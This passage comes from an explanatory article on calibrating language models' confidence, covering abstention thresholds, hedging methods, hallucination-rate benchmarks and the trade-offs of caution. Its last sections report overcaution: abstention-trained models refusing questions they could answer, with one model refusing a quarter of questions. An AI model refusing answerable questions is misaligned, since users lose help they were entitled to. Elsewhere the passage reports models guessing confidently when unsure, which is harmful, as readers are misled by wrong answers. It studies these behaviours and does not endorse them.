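He and colleagues dropped the division. The huge penalties at high thresholds could then dominate training, so they gradually scaled down all the rewards at those thresholds. This doesn't affect when answering is worthwhile, because the rewards for right and wrong answers shrink by the same factor.

In the main experiment, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% made a small model with four billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) abstain on 49% of questions instead of 19%. Its accuracy when it did answer rose from 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% that the prompt asked for. Wrong answers therefore fell from about 26% of all questions to 10%, but right answers also fell, from about 55% to 41%. Giving up about 14 right answers per 100 questions to avoid 16 wrong ones is worthwhile for someone who considers a mistake nine times as bad as a right answer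 is good, but not for someone playing a quiz with no penalty for wrong answers.

He and colleagues also trained a larger model and compared it with one trained with RLCR. The two models made about the same number of errors when they answered the same share of questions. The main advantages of building in the threshold are that users don't have to interpret a percentage and can ask the model to be more cautious.

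### Training on repeated answers

Other recent methods estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to state a numerical confidence that matches how consistent their answers are. Another model then turns that number into a natural hedge suited to the reader. People strongly preferred these hedges to those of the best earlier method on qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. The comparison did not measure whether the hedges stopped anyone from accepting a wrong answer.

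Shi, Zhang and Ye (2026), in *SAGE*, also used repeated answers as the target and report lower calibration error and less overconfidence. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead used three language models in place of human readers to rate how confident the wording sounded, then adjusted it accordingly. Using models is cheap, but their ratings may not match how people interpret hedges, particularly since speakers of different languages discount hedges differently.

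Consistency is also an imperfect guide to accuracy, because a model with outdated information may give the same wrong date every time. If its hedging matched this consistency, the model would sound sure of the wrong date. Liu and colleagues recognise that matching hedges to a model's internal confidence is a different goal from matching them to its accuracy, so they also reward accuracy and ordinary calibration during training.

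### How often current models guess

Most of these methods come from experiments on models much smaller than the leading chatbots. The company Artificial Analysis tests the leading models on hard factual questions about business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

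The rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer to the questions it fails to answer correctly, not the share of all its answers that are wrong.

The table gives the rates for four models. The figures for GPT-6.2 Astra come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and those for Claude Opus 5.5 from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). "Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

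| Model | Developer | Effort | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | High | 4% |

The settings have different names, but "high" is the top one for the Gemini models. People who use a chatbot at a lower setting may get a different rate.

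Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It was 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 48 for Claude Opus 5.5. These scores and the hallucination rates imply that Opus gets about 65 of every 100 questions right and 17 wrong, while Carbon gets about 59 right and 5 wrong. They abstain or answer only in part on the rest.

Which model is better therefore depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. With no penalty, Opus scores higher, 65 to 59. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, as it does at a threshold of 75%, Carbon scores higher, by about 44 to 14. A reader who finds one of these answers in a thread sees only the questions that the model answered. On questions this hard, about one in five of Opus's full answers would be wrong, compared with about one in thirteen of Carbon's.

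A low hallucination rate is not enough by itself, since a model that refused every question would score 0%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate but was not among the top three on net score. The third-highest net score was 46, so Argon can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra's high rate looks less bad given its accuracy, which was second only to that of Claude Fable 5.2. If Astra got at least as many questions right as Opus, it got no more than about a fifth of all questions wrong.

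Models have improved on this test. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models gave right answers only slightly more often than wrong ones. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59%, but this doesn't necessarily mean that it guesses more, because Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy between the two results.

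Other hallucination rates may measure something different. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, which the company then changed. An OpenAI spokesperson said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that the changes were fixes to give the best estimate. Variation of that size can't explain the difference between 4.2% and 51%, so the two tests must have used different questions, definitions or both. People who quote such a figure in an argument should say what it is a percentage of.

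### Developers' own rules

Developers' written rules already favour admitting doubt. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a set of rules for its models' behaviour published in May 2024, ranked possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also asks the model to be calibrated about its confidence.

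The hallucination rates of 59% and 50% suggest that a written rule has a limited effect when other parts of training reward guessing. OpenAI's ranking also doesn't settle whether a model that is 60% sure should answer. That depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. The ranking only puts them in order, while the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose would set the size of the difference.

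### The costs of caution

Training a model to abstain can make it withhold answers it could have got right. *KARL* (2026) notes that methods which explicitly train abstention tend to cause too many refusals and make models less accurate overall. In an example from Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, the question was which American number one came from Diana Ross's album *Diana*. The original model correctly named "Upside Down", while the trained one replied that it wasn't familiar with her work. In their automated test, the trained version of Mistral-7B abstained on 25% of questions, up from less than 1%.

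Caution can also drive users away, since people in the medical experiment were less willing to return to a system that used first-person hedges. People notice a refusal immediately, but may never find out that a confident answer was wrong. A company whose chatbot says "I don't know" may therefore lose customers to one whose chatbot guesses, even if its customers would be better informed. Tests that penalise guessing could reduce the pressure to guess by giving models that guess less a higher public ranking, as the net score does for Gemini 4 Carbon.

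The hardest problem is that calibration may fail on unfamiliar topics, where people most need it. He and colleagues trained their models on maths problems and on questions that combine facts from Wikipedia. Across all the test questions combined, the smaller model's accuracy fell short of the requested threshold by an average of only 1.3 percentage points. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, it fell short by 38 points, almost as much as a model trained only to be correct (39 points). The larger model did hardly any better.

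He and colleagues suggest that errors on such questions mostly reflect missing knowledge, which leaves less room for a model to separate the questions it can answer from the ones it can't. But the smaller model got only about 5% of these questions right when it had to answer them all. It could have met a threshold of 50% or 90% more often by refusing nearly everything. It refused more often than the model trained only on correctness, but most of the answers it gave were wrong. A threshold that works well on maths problems could give users false confidence in answers about a county's voting rules.

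A well-calibrated hedge is often better than a refusal for the person asking, because an answer that is 60% likely to be right still contains some information. But a refusal may be safer for the readers of a thread, because a member can cut "I'm not sure, but" from a hedged answer before pasting it. The refusal doesn't protect readers if the member then asks another chatbot that is more willing to guess.
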